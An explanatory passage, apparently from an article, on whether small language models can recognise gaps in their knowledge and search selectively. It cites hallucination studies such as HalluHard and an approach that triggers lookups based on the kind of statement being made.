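Selective search requires a model to detect when it lacks a fact, and critics of small models doubt that a model with little knowledge can do this. Thinking mode makes the problem worse because the model's reasoning may include dozens of factual claims, and searching for each one is impractical.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and the same questions about invented ones. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure titles appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess, while invented titles don't appear at all.

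On this explanation, a model is more likely to guess about a fact it half knows than about one it has never seen. A model that had never read about Motavita might treat the town like an invented place and look it up, while one that had seen the name a few times might guess a founding year. Leaving obscure facts out could then make it easier for a model to recognize its own gaps. This doesn't happen automatically, though, since the small Qwen3.5 models guess on most of the questions they can't answer.

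A missed search can also lead to errors later in a conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers. On the topics where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next, apparently because the models built on their own earlier mistakes.

Van der Giessen replies that a small model asked a bare factual question should admit ignorance and look up the answer. He points to coding agents, which read the documentation for the installed version of a library before calling its functions, even if they remember how the functions work. A model that checks by habit doesn't need to be good at judging its own memory.

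Feldman and colleagues' model is trained to start a lookup wherever the annotated text had a fact, so the kind of statement it is making triggers the lookup, regardless of its confidence. For example, the words "Motavita was founded in" call for a date even if the model has learned nothing about Motavita. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, which means that the model had often failed to search when it should have. On PopQA, though, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong snippet, and fewer came from not searching.

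Little evidence yet shows how well small models with search handle difficult questions. On HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search was 71.8% for GPT-5, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, but Fan and colleagues gave search only to two of the largest models. OpenAI's low hallucination rates for small models with browsing were measured on subjects that the web covers well. A cognitive core would also have to find crucial details deep in long PDFs, such as legal rulings or medical guidelines.
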